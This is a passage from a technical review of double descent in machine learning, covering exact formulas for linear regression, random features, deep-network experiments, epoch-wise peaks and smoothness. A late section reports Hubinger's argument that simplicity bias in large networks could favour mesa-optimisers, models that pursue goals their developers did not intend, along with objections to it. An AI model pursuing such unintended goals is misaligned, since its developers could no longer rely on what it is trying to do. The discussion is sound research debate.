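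For neural networks, the small-norm explanation was a conjecture. Belkin and colleagues cited considerable experimental evidence and some theory that the usual training methods favour small norms, and wrote that their network results were compatible with this. They did not plot a norm for the networks, although they had plotted one for the random features. In 2021 Belkin suggested a possible route to a proof. Some very wide networks are almost linear in their parameters near their starting weights, so training them by gradient descent is close to fitting a kernel machine. He considered it undecided whether this could explain how networks generalise in practice.

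## Why the peak occurs: the exact solution for linear regression, from 2019

The small-norm explanation did not predict how high the peak would be or whether error had to fall beyond it. For linear regression, both questions have exact answers. In 1983, Breiman and Freedman worked out the expected test error of least squares with normally distributed features, but only for models with no more parameters than examples. In March 2019, *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation*, by Hastie, Montanari and colleagues, and *Two models of double descent for weak features*, by Belkin, Hsu and Xu, extended the calculation to models with more parameters than examples.

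### Splitting the error in two

Suppose there are $n$ training examples with $p$ features each, and the labels follow

$$y = X\beta+\varepsilon,$$

where each row of $X$ is one example, $\beta$ holds the $p$ true parameters and $\varepsilon$ is label noise with variance $\sigma^2$. The entries of $X$ are independent normal numbers with mean 0 and variance 1. Such features are called isotropic, because the inputs vary equally in every direction. The learner uses the minimum-norm solution $\hat\beta$, which is ordinary least squares when $p<n$. With isotropic features, the expected squared error on a new noise-free label is simply $\|\hat\beta-\beta\|^2$. Error on noisy labels is higher by $\sigma^2$.

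When $p>n$, we can put the labels into the formula for the minimum-norm solution:

$$\hat\beta = X^\top(XX^\top)^{-1}(X\beta+\varepsilon)=P\beta+X^\top(XX^\top)^{-1}\varepsilon.$$

Here $P$ keeps the part of a vector that is a weighted sum of training inputs and removes the rest. The training data contain no information about the removed part, $\beta-P\beta$, and the minimum-norm solution sets it to zero. The noise, by contrast, only moves $\hat\beta$ within the weighted sums of training inputs. The two errors are therefore at right angles, and by Pythagoras's theorem their squares add:

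$$\mathbb E\|\hat\beta-\beta\|^2=\mathbb E\|\beta-P\beta\|^2+\sigma^2\,\mathbb E\,\mathrm{tr}\,(XX^\top)^{-1}.$$

The trace, tr, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries.

The first term follows from symmetry. Isotropic inputs have no preferred direction, so $n$ of them span a random $n$-dimensional subspace of the $p$-dimensional space, which on average captures a fraction $n/p$ of the squared length of $\beta$. The fit misses the rest, $\|\beta\|^2(1-n/p)$. With 100 examples and 200 features, it misses half the signal even if the labels contain no noise.

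For the second term, each diagonal entry of $(XX^\top)^{-1}$ is 1 divided by the squared length of one example's remainder, which is the part of that example that is not a weighted sum of the others. That squared length averages $p-n+1$, which is the $101-n$ of the earlier example with 100 parameters. Its reciprocal averages $1/(p-n-1)$, which is more than $1/(p-n+1)$ because the occasional very short remainder has a very large reciprocal. Adding up the $n$ entries and multiplying by $\sigma^2$ gives a noise term of $\sigma^2 n/(p-n-1)$.

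Below the threshold, least squares has no bias, and its variance is the same as above it but with $n$ and $p$ swapped, $\sigma^2p/(n-p-1)$. At the training inputs, the variance is $\sigma^2p/n$, which grows linearly with $p$ and is the variance term in the textbook U-shaped curve. With 100 examples and 90 parameters, the variance is $0.9\sigma^2$ at the training inputs and $10\sigma^2$ at new ones.

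In Belkin and colleagues' formula, the expected error is infinite when $p$ is $n-1$, $n$ or $n+1$. Any single training set still gives a finite error, but very large errors are common enough to make the average infinite. Belkin and colleagues also prove that, away from the threshold, almost every training set gives an error close to the average when $n$ is large.

### The smallest singular value

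Another way to write the noise term shows which directions do the damage. A matrix's singular values $s_1,\dots,s_n$ measure how strongly it stretches vectors along a set of perpendicular directions, and

$$\mathrm{tr}\,(XX^\top)^{-1}=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{1}{s_i^2}.$$

In directions where the inputs hardly vary, the singular value $s_i$ is small, and the fit amplifies the noise by dividing it by $s_i$, as with the near-parallel examples A and B. A single very small singular value can dominate the sum.

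With isotropic features and $p>n$, the smallest singular value is unlikely to fall much below $\sqrt p-\sqrt n$. For 100 examples, $(\sqrt p-\sqrt n)^2$ is about 470 with 1,000 features, 17 with 200 and 0.24 with 110.

An illustration adapted from Nakkiran's *More Data Can Hurt for Linear Regression* (2019) shows how one input can make the smallest singular value collapse. There are 100 features and 99 examples, each of length 10 and along its own axis, so all 99 singular values equal 10. A typical new random example also has a length of about 10, but it lies nearly entirely along the 99 axes already in use, with a component of only about 1 along the remaining axis. Adding it reduces the smallest singular value from 10 to about 0.7 or less.

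The damage also compounds. Nakkiran calculates that if the trace is currently $T$, one more example raises it by roughly $(1+T)/(p-n)$. As $n$ approaches $p$, the divisor shrinks while the existing $T$ makes each step larger. Solving for $T$ gives $n/(p-n)$, the same answer as before for large matrices. (The same formula, read with $p$ fixed, implies that extra training data can raise test error.)

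The height of the peak depends on the normal distribution, but its location does not. *Analysis of Interpolating Regression Models and the Double Descent Phenomenon* (McKelvey, 2023) uses a standard matrix theorem to show that, whatever the features are, adding one never raises the smallest singular value while $p<n$ and never lowers it once $p\ge n$. Below the threshold, the smallest singular value is the minimum length of $Xv$ over unit vectors $v$, and a new column only adds more choices of $v$. From the threshold on, it is the minimum length of $X^\top u$ over unit vectors $u$, and a new column adds a squared term to the squared length of each $X^\top u$.

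The smallest singular value may therefore not change at all, so a peak is not inevitable. McKelvey takes ten evenly spaced inputs and thirty waves with frequencies 0, 1/30, 2/30 and so on. Adding every third wave first makes the first ten columns perpendicular and equally long. All the singular values are then equal up to the threshold, and at ten waves the noise adds only $\sigma^2$ to the squared error in the coefficients. Adding the same thirty waves in order of frequency instead gives nearly parallel columns.

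### The whole curve for isotropic features

Hastie and colleagues let $n$ and $p$ grow together with the ratio $\gamma=p/n$ fixed. (This is the inverse of the physicists' $\alpha$.) The small corrections of 1 then vanish, and the error, without the unavoidable $\sigma^2$, tends to

$$\begin{cases}\sigma^2\,\dfrac{\gamma}{1-\gamma} & \gamma<1,\\[2ex] \|\beta\|^2\Big(1-\dfrac1\gamma\Big)+\dfrac{\sigma^2}{\gamma-1} & \gamma>1.\end{cases}$$

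The formulas hold for any features with independent entries that have mean 0, variance 1 and slightly more than four finite moments, so the features need not be normal. With $\|\beta\|^2=1$ and $\sigma^2=0.25$, the formulas give the following values. The last column is the squared norm of the fitted parameters, which comes from a companion formula.

| $\gamma=p/n$ | Missed signal | Noise term | Error | Squared norm of $\hat\beta$ |
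|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1.25 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 2.25 | 2.25 | 3.25 |
| 1.1 | 0.09 | 2.50 | 2.59 | 3.41 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.03 | 0.93 | 0.13 |

Beyond the peak, the error falls because the noise is spread over more and more parameters. This second descent ends at $\gamma=2$ with an error of 0.75, three times the error at $\gamma=0.5$. After that, the error from the missed signal grows faster than the error from noise shrinks, and the total climbs back towards 1, the error from predicting zero everywhere. The lowest error is always on the small-$\gamma$ side of the peak, whatever the strength of the signal. If the noise variance is at least $\|\beta\|^2$, an overparameterised model of this kind never beats predicting zero.

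The last two rows do not fit the small-norm explanation well. Between $\gamma=2$ and $\gamma=10$ the norm keeps falling but the error rises, because the norm is now shrinking mainly as the solution captures less of the signal.

The comparison across $\gamma$ also differs somewhat from the experiment that Belkin's group ran on digits. Here $\beta$ has exactly $p$ entries, so the true function gets more complicated as the model grows, and a small $\gamma$ means an easy problem. Imitating the digit experiment requires keeping the true function fixed while changing how much of it the model can represent.

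### Features that are weak but plentiful

Belkin and colleagues did this by letting the labels depend on $D$ features, of which the learner sees only $p$. Let $s$ be the sum of squares of the true parameters on the features it sees and $u$ the sum on the others. The unseen features vary independently of the seen ones, so to the learner their contribution looks exactly like extra label noise. The total error, this time including $\sigma^2$, is

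$$\begin{cases}(u+\sigma^2)\Big(1+\dfrac{p}{n-p-1}\Big) & p\le n-2,\\[2ex] s\Big(1-\dfrac np\Big)+(u+\sigma^2)\Big(1+\dfrac{n}{p-n-1}\Big) & p\ge n+2.\end{cases}$$

If the learner picks its features at random, then on average $s=\|\beta\|^2p/D$ and $u=\|\beta\|^2(1-p/D)$. Each new feature now turns a little of what looked like noise into signal, and past the threshold it also spreads the remaining noise more thinly. Take 100 examples, 1,000 features that matter equally, $\|\beta\|^2=1$ and $\sigma^2=0.01$:

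| Features seen, $p$ | Missed signal among seen features | Unseen signal and noise, amplified | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.01 | 1.01 |
| 50 | 0 | 1.94 | 1.94 |
| 90 | 0 | 10.1 | 10.1 |
| 110 | 0.01 | 10.9 | 10.9 |
| 200 | 0.10 | 1.63 | 1.73 |
| 1,000 | 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.91 |

This time the largest model is best. The proof applies whenever $\|\beta\|^2/\sigma^2$ exceeds $D/(D-n-1)$. Here that threshold is about 1.11, and the actual ratio is 100.

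However, an error of 0.91 is only about a tenth lower than the error with no features, and the model needs more than half of the 1,000 features to achieve even that. The curve also has no first descent, because error rises from the first features added. Belkin and colleagues call the curve degenerate for this reason.

A first descent appears when the learner knows which features matter. Belkin and colleagues compare random selection with a "prescient" learner that adds features in order of importance. They use 40 training examples, 100 features, $\sigma^2=0.04$ and squared true parameters that fall off as $1/j^2$. By their formula, the prescient learner does best with 14 features, for an error of about 0.12. Using all 100 gives 0.67, which is the lowest error a learner choosing at random can reach. The advice to use every feature therefore depends on not knowing which ones are useful. Belkin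 and colleagues think learners usually lack this knowledge in image and speech recognition, but not in scientific work with carefully chosen variables.

### Features that share hidden causes

Many datasets have correlated features. Neighbouring pixels in an image, for instance, often have similar values. Hastie and colleagues also solved this case, where the error depends on how $\beta$ aligns with the directions in which the inputs vary most. If $\beta$ is spread evenly over those directions, the error curve looks much like the isotropic one.

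The result is different if a few hidden variables drive both the features and the labels. Each feature is then a noisy measurement of those variables, so adding features improves the estimate of them, whereas in the isotropic model it only spreads the noise more thinly. For natural choices of the parameters, error falls steadily beyond the threshold and is lowest when $p/n$ is largest. This is the most convincing of the linear explanations for why large models might be good, rather than just better than models at the peak.

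### Random features solved exactly

In the regression models so far, the features come with the data. Random-feature models, like the one behind the digit curve, manufacture them, so the number of parameters can change while the data and the truth stay the same. Mei and Montanari (2019), in *The generalization error of random features regression*, solved a model of this kind. Its inputs are random points on a sphere in $d$ dimensions, and it predicts with

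$$f(x)=\sum_{a=1}^{N}c_a\,\varphi\big(\langle\theta_a,x\rangle/\sqrt d\big),$$

where the $\theta_a$ are random directions and $\varphi$ is a nonlinear function such as ReLU. This is a network with one hidden layer whose first layer stays frozen, so training sets only the coefficients $c_a$. They let $N$, $n$ and $d$ all grow with their ratios fixed.

For ReLU features, a linear true function of strength 1, exact labels and three examples per input dimension, the formula gives a lowest error below the threshold of about 0.62, with roughly half as many features as examples. At the threshold, $N=n$, the error is infinite. It falls to 0.17 with twice as many features as examples and approaches 0.03 in very wide models. Double descent can therefore occur without hidden features or mistaken labels, and here the second minimum is far lower than the first.

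The peak remains without label noise, as it did for class labels of +1 and −1, because the random features cannot represent a linear function exactly. Mei and Montanari prove that two components of the error, which they call bias and variance, diverge at $N=n$ and fall steadily beyond it. They average over label noise alone, so their bias includes scatter from the random choice of inputs and features. Nakkiran also averages over the inputs, and counts part of the isotropic model's missed signal as variance. The total error is the same under either definition, but a statement that "the bias diverges" means little unless the definition is given.

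In their model, when $N$ and $n$ are proportional to $d$, random features can learn only the linear part of the target function, and the rest acts as noise however wide the model is. They simulated three sets of labels with 300 examples in 100 dimensions. One set came from a linear function plus noise of variance 0.5. The other two had no noise, and each came from the same linear function plus a different quadratic part, also of variance 0.5. The three error curves nearly coincided. Being able to learn only linear functions seriously limits what the theory covers, because neural networks are normally used to learn nonlinear ones.

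Mei and Montanari also find that when the signal is strong enough, the best very wide model uses a vanishingly small penalty on large coefficients, so it very nearly interpolates. The nonlinearity itself acts on the fit much like an explicit penalty, because it makes each example look more similar to itself than the linear part of the features would.

Mei and Montanari's proof keeps the penalty fixed while the model and data grow to infinity, and only then lets the penalty shrink to zero. They conjectured that the minimum-norm solution gives the same answer, but did not prove that the order of the two limits can be swapped. Their simulations with a penalty of $10^{-8}$ agree closely with the formula.

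### Both sides of the curve for random waves

Belkin and colleagues had a second model in their 2019 paper, with waves on a circle in place of normal features. They solved it only above the threshold and only for exact labels. Xu and colleagues supplied the other side and the noise in 2026. Let $a=n/D$ and $b=p/D$ be the fractions of the $D$ possible sample points and waves that the learner gets, and let $\sigma^2$ now be the total energy of the noise relative to the signal. For large $D$ the squared error in the coefficients is

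$$1-2a+(1+\sigma^2)\frac{a(1-a)}{b-a}\qquad\text{when } b>a,$$

and the same expression with $a$ and $b$ exchanged when $b<a$.

According to this formula, when labels are exact, a genuine first descent occurs only with samples at more than half of the $D$ points. At $a=0.9$, error starts at 1 with no waves, falls to 0.6 when the model has 60% of them, goes to infinity at 90% and drops to 0.1 with the full set. Xu and colleagues compared their finite-size formula with simulations using 512 and 1,024 waves, averaging 50 random draws at each point, and found almost perfect agreement.

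They also repaired a gap in the 2019 proof, which had assumed that any selection of sample points and waves gives a matrix of full rank. This assumption fails even with four points and four waves. The first and third waves take equal values at the first and third points, so the matrix for those two waves and two points does not have full rank. Such coincidences are too rare to matter in a large random selection, so the 2019 formula for exact labels still holds.

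### What the proofs assume about the data and the model

All these results concern models that are linear in their parameters, use squared error and, in effect, take the minimum-norm solution. Most also assume highly symmetric features. *Shaping double descent in quantum extreme learning through model design* (2026) re-proves the Gaussian theorem for regression on features from a quantum system. It describes isotropic Gaussian features as essentially white noise that is seldom useful in practice, and uses them only to make a first proof clear before treating a more general case.

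The exact distribution of the features seems to matter less than that suggests. In one test, Hastie and colleagues passed 100 normal inputs through a random layer with a purely nonlinear response, which produced features that were neither normal nor independent. They proved that the error of the minimum-norm fit still approaches the isotropic formula, and simulations with 200 examples followed it. They use the term universality for the idea that only the averages and correlations matter for many kinds of feature. This has been proved in some cases but remains a hypothesis in others, including for the features of a trained network.

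The theory carries over to neural networks that stay almost linear in their weights throughout training, as some very wide ones do. Hastie and colleagues point out that the features in their model are given in advance, while a network normally learns its features and its predictions together, and this could considerably change how an exact fit behaves. Zhao similarly cautions that such theorems may explain why very wide networks train successfully but do not explain how they learn features.

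*Six Lectures on Linearized Neural Networks* gives a condition under which the linear approximation holds. Let $\Phi$ be the matrix of slopes of the network's outputs on the training examples with respect to its weights, at the start of training. Let $s_{\min}$ be its smallest singular value, $\Delta$ the change in weights that the linear model needs for an exact fit, and $L$ a measure of how fast the slopes change as the weights move. A nearly linear exact fit exists if

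$$L\;\le\;\frac{s_{\min}}{4\,\|\Delta\|}.$$

Near the linear model's interpolation threshold, $s_{\min}$ falls sharply and $\Delta$ grows, so the right-hand side of the condition becomes very small. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a network that doesn't meet it might still stay close to linear. However, the guarantee is weakest at the threshold, so the height of a real network's peak has to be measured experimentally.

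## Deep networks: the peak across model size and training time, from 2019

Belkin and colleagues used neural networks with a single hidden layer, and much of the height of their peak in test error came from reusing weights. In December 2019, Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues reported in *Deep Double Descent* that the peak also appears in much deeper networks trained from random starting weights at every size. They also found that a network's test error can fall, rise and fall again during a single training run.

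Nakkiran and colleagues used three families of network. ResNet18 is an 18-layer convolutional network with shortcut connections that carry signals past some of its layers. Its successive blocks have $k$, $2k$, $4k$ and $8k$ filters, and they varied $k$ up to the standard value of 64. They scaled a plainer five-layer convolutional network in the same way, and it has about 1.56 million parameters at $k=64$. For translation they used Transformers, the usual type of network for language, and varied how many numbers represent each piece of a word.

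The image networks trained on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, a similar set with 100 classes instead of ten. Their training loss was cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability the network gives to the correct label. They trained for 4,000 epochs with Adam, a form of gradient descent that adapts the step size for each weight, or typically for 500,000 steps with ordinary stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates the slope from a small batch of examples. The Transformers trained for 80,000 steps on 160,000 German–English sentence pairs or 200,000 English–French ones.

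In some runs, Nakkiran and colleagues gave 5, 10, 15 or 20% of the training images a random wrong label. They drew these labels once, before training, so the same mistakes appeared in every epoch and a network could memorise them.

### Peaks and plateaus as networks widen

With no added label noise, the test error of ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 levelled off around the interpolation threshold and then kept falling. With 5% label noise the plateau became a peak, and more noise made it higher. OpenAI, where one of the researchers worked, described the peak without added noise as "smaller and easy to miss".

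Both types of image network had a peak on CIFAR-100 without any added noise, and so did the Transformers on both translation tasks. But Stephenson and Lee (2021), in *When and how epochwise double descent happens*, avoided CIFAR-100 because it has many more wrong or ambiguous labels than CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-100 peak therefore doesn't show that a peak can occur without any noise in the labels. The training method also mattered on unaltered CIFAR-10 images, where the five-layer networks had a peak when trained with Adam but not with SGD.

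Nakkiran and colleagues think the underlying cause of the peak is a mismatch between the data and what the network can represent, and that label noise is one way to create this mismatch. If a fixed rule changed some of the labels but was too complicated for the network to learn, the network would have the same peak as with random mistakes, even though a perfect classifier could still predict every label. The exact solution for random features supports this view, since it still has a peak when the labels contain no noise.

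Making the training set harder to fit moves both the threshold and the peak towards larger networks. Label noise has this effect because the network has to memorise the wrong labels. Data augmentation, here random shifting and mirroring of the images, has it because the network has to fit more versions of each image. Adding training examples also moves the threshold and the peak, and for some network sizes it raises test error. The peak does not always fall exactly at the threshold. When Gamba, Englesson and colleagues (2022) repeated the ResNet18 experiment with augmentation in *Deep Double Descent via Smooth Interpolation*, test error peaked in networks slightly smaller than the threshold size.

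### Effective model complexity

Since the threshold moves with noise, augmentation and training method, the number of parameters cannot locate it. Nakkiran and colleagues replaced that number with effective model complexity (EMC), the largest number of examples that a training procedure can fit with close to zero training error:

$$\mathrm{EMC}_{\mathcal D,\varepsilon}(\mathcal T)=\max\big\{\,n \;:\; \mathbb E_{S\sim\mathcal D^n}\big[\mathrm{Error}_S(\mathcal T(S))\big]\le\varepsilon\,\big\}.$$

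Here $\mathcal T$ is the whole training procedure, including the network's size and the number of steps. $S$ is a set of $n$ examples from the source $\mathcal D$, and $\mathrm{Error}_S$ is the average error on that set. To measure the EMC, one would train on larger and larger sets until the average training error exceeded $\varepsilon$. For random Fourier features, the EMC is the number of features. Rademacher complexity does not depend on the real labels or the length of training, so it cannot predict a peak that moves with both.

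Their generalised double descent hypothesis covers neural networks on natural data and has three parts:

- If the EMC is sufficiently smaller than the number of training examples $n$, any change to the procedure that raises it will lower test error.
- If the EMC is sufficiently larger than $n$, the same is true.
- If the EMC is about equal to $n$, raising it may lower test error or increase it.

Nakkiran and colleagues call the hypothesis informal. They have no principled way to choose $\varepsilon$ and use 0.1 as a rule of thumb. They also do not define "sufficiently", and they do not completely understand how the width of the critical interval around $n$ depends on the data and the training procedure.

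The choice of $\varepsilon$ affects how many wrong labels a network must memorise to meet the threshold. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and 20% label noise, a network that has learned every true label and memorised no wrong ones has a training error of 20%, so it must memorise half of the wrong labels to reach 10%. With 5% noise, the same network meets the threshold without memorising any.

The third part also makes the hypothesis hard to refute. It allows a peak, a plateau or a steady fall near the threshold, so only results outside an interval of unknown width can contradict it. Outside that interval, the second part makes a strong prediction. Isotropic linear regression violates this prediction, because its error starts rising again once the model has enough parameters, but the hypothesis doesn't cover linear regression. Stephenson and Lee noted in 2021 that nobody had observed such a late rise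 in deep networks.

### A peak during training

Longer training raises the EMC, so a network can cross its interpolation threshold during training. Nakkiran and colleagues tracked the test error of ResNet18s of different widths on CIFAR-10 with 20% label noise. In small networks, which never got close to fitting the data, test error kept falling. In medium-sized networks, which only just reached zero training error, it fell and then rose, so stopping early worked best. In large networks, it fell, rose to a peak near the point where training error approached zero, and fell again.

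This epoch-wise double descent occurred with three optimisers and three step-size schedules. In some runs with 10% label noise, the final test error was lower than the first minimum, so stopping when test error began to rise would have produced a worse network. Nakkiran and colleagues pointed out that epoch-wise double descent conflicts with the common picture of training as a learning phase followed by an overfitting phase.

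The epoch-wise peak seems to depend more on label noise than the model-wise peak does. In their summary of results, the epoch-wise peak appears only in settings with added label noise. Without added noise, CIFAR-100 and both translation tasks show a peak as the network gets larger, but not as training continues.

The peak across training time is also harder to explain than the peak across model size, because extra parameters give a linear model new exact fits to choose from, but extra epochs add no parameters. Rohin Shah objected that gradient descent would have to memorise the noise in one way and then rearrange the weights to memorise it in a better way, which he found implausible.

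### Fast features and slow features

Heckel and Yilmaz proposed in 2020 that the epoch-wise curve is a sum of ordinary U-shaped curves. Different features of the data have their own bias-variance trade-offs, which occur at different times because gradient descent learns the features at different speeds. Stephenson and Lee built a solvable linear model on a similar idea, assuming that the features learned first are noisy and that other features are clean and informative but slow to learn.

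Let $x$ be the eigenvalue that measures how much the inputs vary in one direction, $\eta$ the step size and $v$ the variance of the noise in that direction. After $t$ steps from zero, a fraction $q=(1-\eta x)^t$ of the way to the final parameter remains. If the true parameter has variance 1, the direction contributes

$$q^2+\frac{v}{x}(1-q)^2$$

to the expected test error. The first term is signal not yet learned, and the second is noise already absorbed. For an illustration, take one fast, noisy direction with $x=1$, one slow, clean direction with $x=0.01$, and a step size of 0.1. The total error starts at 2.

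| Noise variance $v$ | First minimum | Peak | Final error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | none | none | 0.1 |
| 1 | 1.49 (step 7) | 1.90 (step 45) | 1 |
| 2 | 1.66 (step 4) | 2.88 (step 52) | 2 |

With little noise, the error falls throughout training. With moderate noise, the fast direction overfits within a few dozen steps, and the slow direction then takes until about step 360 to bring the error below its first minimum. With more noise, the error still falls a second time but stays above its first minimum, so stopping at step 4 would have been better.

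Stephenson and Lee found the same sequence in ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, averaging ten runs at each setting. Test error only fell without label noise, and a small peak appeared at 2.5% noise. At the standard width, training to the end gave the lowest error at 2.5% to 5% noise, but at 10% the first minimum was lower. Nakkiran and colleagues had used different training settings and found that the final error was lower than the first minimum in some runs at 10%, so these thresholds don't hold in every setup.

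They also removed the peak in two ways. In one experiment, they kept only the 100 directions in which the training images vary most, which account for 90% of the variance. The peak disappeared, but the network classified new images less well, as expected if the discarded directions held useful information that the network learns slowly. In the other, they interrupted training at various points and used a formula to set the last layer's weights to approximately the values they would eventually reach. This removed the peak at every noise level up to 40%, and test error was the same as or lower than with standard training.

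The second procedure crosses the threshold without a peak, so crossing the threshold isn't enough to cause one. Stephenson and Lee call the procedure a counterexample to the EMC hypothesis, but strictly speaking it isn't one, because under the hypothesis error only *may* rise there. Unlike the hypothesis, their account predicts how much noise is needed for a peak.

### Later accounts of the epoch-wise curve

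Kubo, Uda and Iida (2026), in *Deep Exploration of Epoch-wise Double Descent in Noisy Data*, trained three fully connected networks on CIFAR-10 with 30% label noise for up to a million epochs, and tracked correctly and incorrectly labelled images separately. Only the largest network, with seven layers, had a second descent in test loss. It learned the correctly labelled images in the first 100 epochs, then began to memorise the wrong labels, and its test loss rose. By about epoch 7,000 it had fitted the wrong labels well, and its test loss started to fall again.

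Kubo and colleagues compared the network's average internal activity for correctly labelled images of a class, such as frogs, with its average for mislabelled ones. The two averages grew apart during training, especially in the later layers. They propose that one part of the network comes to hold the general pattern while another memorises the wrong labels. This would answer Shah's objection, because the network could keep the wrong labels it had memorised while reducing the damage they do to other predictions. But separation alone is not enough to produce a second descent, because their five-layer network had none, even though it separated the two groups about as well and fitted the training data equally closely.

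de Mello Koch and Ghosh (2025), in *A Two-Phase Perspective on Deep Learning Dynamics*, divide training into a fast curve-fitting phase and a slow compression phase, in which the network discards details of its inputs that don't help it predict. They connect the second descent to grokking, where a network that has memorised its training data starts to do well on new examples only much later. Their Transformers learned two algorithmic tasks, division modulo 96 and the multiplication table of a group of permutations. On the division task, training error vanished after about 5,000 steps, but test accuracy took about 100,000 to reach its maximum. On both tasks, test error began its second descent at about the time when the information that the hidden layers carried about the inputs began to shrink.

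These tasks have no label noise, so an epoch-wise peak can occur without it. The evidence that compression causes the peak is weaker, since it consists of events that coincide in two small experiments. In *A Dynamic View of the Double Descent*, Borkar (2025) also uses two speeds but derives them from the mathematics of gradient descent, and offers the result only as a plausible explanation.

Differences in learning speed may have causes other than wrong labels. In *Double Descent and Overparameterization in Particle Physics Data* (2025), large networks that sorted simulated collisions into four classes had an epoch-wise peak when some classes were much rarer than others, but not when all four were equally common. The paper suggests that the imbalance changes how fast the network learns individual features. However, the datasets also differed in size, with 7 million events in the unbalanced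 set and 800,000 in the balanced one.

### Vanishing curvature at the threshold

Nakkiran and colleagues took their intuition for model-wise double descent from linear regression, where there is effectively only one exact fit at the threshold, and it is very sensitive to noise. *Phenomenology of Double Descent in Finite-Width Neural Networks* turns this intuition into a calculation using the Hessian $H$, the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss.

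The calculation adds one new example to a trained network's $n$ examples. Let $g$ be the slope of the loss on that example with respect to the weights. Retraining moves the weights by about $-H^{-1}g/(n+1)$, which lowers the loss on the new example by about $g^\top H^{-1}g/(n+1)$. Before retraining, the example was new to the network, so its average loss was the test loss. Therefore

$$\text{test loss}\;\approx\;\text{loss on the example after adding it}\;+\;\frac{1}{n+1}\,\mathbb E\big[g^\top H^{-1}g\big].$$

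As the smallest nonzero eigenvalue of $H$ shrinks, the last term grows in inverse proportion to it. In linear regression, this corresponds to dividing by the square of a small singular value. For a network with one output and $p$ parameters, the paper proves a lower bound with $(\sqrt n-c\sqrt p)^2$ in the denominator, where $c$ is a constant. The proof relies on assumptions about how the network's slopes are distributed at the start and how much they change. The bound goes to infinity where $\sqrt n=c\sqrt p$. It also grows with label noise, through the size of $g$.

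In networks with two and three layers, trained on a small version of the digit task, the smallest nonzero eigenvalue did drop towards zero where test loss peaked. The networks had to be small because the computation needed to find every eigenvalue grows as $p^3$. With cross-entropy, all the eigenvalues collapsed near the threshold. Test loss rose sharply there, but the share of misclassified examples rose only slightly, much like the faint peaks in Nakkiran and colleagues' image networks without added noise.

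This is good evidence that deep networks and linear regression have a peak for similar reasons. It is weaker evidence about the second descent, because a lower bound cannot show that large networks have a low test loss. The approximation is also least reliable at the peak, since it assumes that one new example barely moves the weights.

### Averaging and smoothness

If the peak comes from settling on one fragile fit, averaging many fits should reduce it. Nakkiran and colleagues found that a vote among five ResNet18s helped most near the threshold. *Understanding Double Descent through Universal Compression* (Cheng and Spiegel, 2026) compared ordinary SGD with an approximate Bayesian method, which uses random noise to keep the weights moving among plausible settings and averages the predictions from many of them. On CIFAR-10 with 20% label noise, the five-layer networks trained by SGD had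 the usual peak in test loss, while the Bayesian average had no pronounced peak. With completely random labels, the SGD networks of width 14 had an average loss of 8.66, while the Bayesian average had a loss of 2.30, the same as assigning equal probabilities to all ten classes.

The Bayesian method also favours small weights, and averaging alone had less effect. With 20% noise, averaging at least 32 SGD networks removed the rise in error between widths 8 and 10. With random labels, averaging 16 networks did not remove the rise in loss between widths 10 and 14. Cheng and Spiegel still say double descent in modern deep learning is not well understood.

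Gamba and colleagues examined how the fitted function changes with network size. They measured how sharply the training loss changes when an image changes slightly, both at the training images and in small neighbourhoods around them. In convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10 with 20% label noise, this sharpness peaked at the interpolation threshold and then fell rapidly as the networks grew. The sharpness followed a similar course during training in networks large enough to interpolate.

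The large networks gave the wrong label to a whole neighbourhood of images around each mislabelled one. They did better on average because they were also smooth around the correctly labelled images, which were the majority. This contradicts a common picture of how large models tolerate noise, based on polynomials of very high degree, which can pass through a noisy point in a narrow spike and stay close to the true curve everywhere else.

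Smoothness therefore helps only where the labels are right. Gamba and colleagues confirmed this on CIFAR-100 by corrupting 80% of the labels in 20 of the classes. Test error followed a double-descent curve on the other 80 classes but not on the corrupted ones. When they randomised every label in CIFAR-10, networks past the threshold still became smoother as they grew, but their accuracy on new images stayed near chance.

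### Hubinger's argument about inductive bias

In *Understanding “Deep Double Descent”*, the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger used double descent to argue that large networks are biased towards simple functions. A training method's inductive bias is its tendency to select some models over others that fit the data equally well. Hubinger reasoned that a network at the threshold may have only one realistic exact fit, in which case this bias has no effect. A larger network has many exact fits, so the bias can affect which one gradient descent finds.

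In *Inductive biases stick around*, published on 18 December 2019, Hubinger argued that inductive bias still matters as models and datasets grow, because once models fit the training data exactly, any further improvement has to come from the bias. Some people had expected it to stop mattering, just as enough evidence overwhelms a Bayesian's prior beliefs. If gradient descent favours simplicity, then among networks with zero training error, the larger ones are in some sense simpler.

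Hubinger was concerned about mesa-optimisation, in which a trained model itself searches for actions that achieve some goal, possibly not the one its developers intended. A search procedure can be a compact way to produce many good outputs, so a strong bias towards simplicity might make such models more likely. Making models larger would not weaken that bias.

One commenter replied that the peak appears only when people train far longer than necessary, and that stopping early removes it. Hubinger accepted the point about the peak but still argued that larger models have better inductive biases. The commenter agreed that these biases might improve with size, but saw no reason for a sudden change at the threshold.

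Shah doubted that the argument would apply to powerful AI systems. He expected them to have too much training data to fit exactly, as the largest GPT-2 language model already did. He also thought that the case for mesa-optimisation should not rest on double descent, since humans pursue goals without being overparameterised in this sense.

John Maxwell questioned the word "simple", which can mean either that a function is smooth or that it has a short description. One doesn't imply the other. Hubinger's concern about search procedures depends on short descriptions, whereas the small-norm explanation of double descent concerns smoothness. Gamba and colleagues' later experiment with random labels supports Maxwell's distinction. A network that has memorised 50,000 random labels cannot have a short description, because it has to store those labels, yet past the threshold, larger networks were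 still smoother.

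## More training data can raise the error, and regularisation can prevent it, from 2019

Adding training examples moves the interpolation threshold, and with it the peak in test error, towards larger models. A fixed model with far more parameters than it needs to fit a small training set can therefore reach the peak as the set grows, and its test error rises over some range of training set sizes. This effect is called sample-wise non-monotonicity.

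More data also lowers the error curve as a whole, so extra examples raise a model's error only where the shift of the peak outweighs that improvement. Vallet's group plotted a curve of this kind in 1989. In December 2019 Nakkiran and colleagues reported the effect in deep networks, and Nakkiran published a short explanation of it for linear regression.

### A thousand parameters and a growing training set

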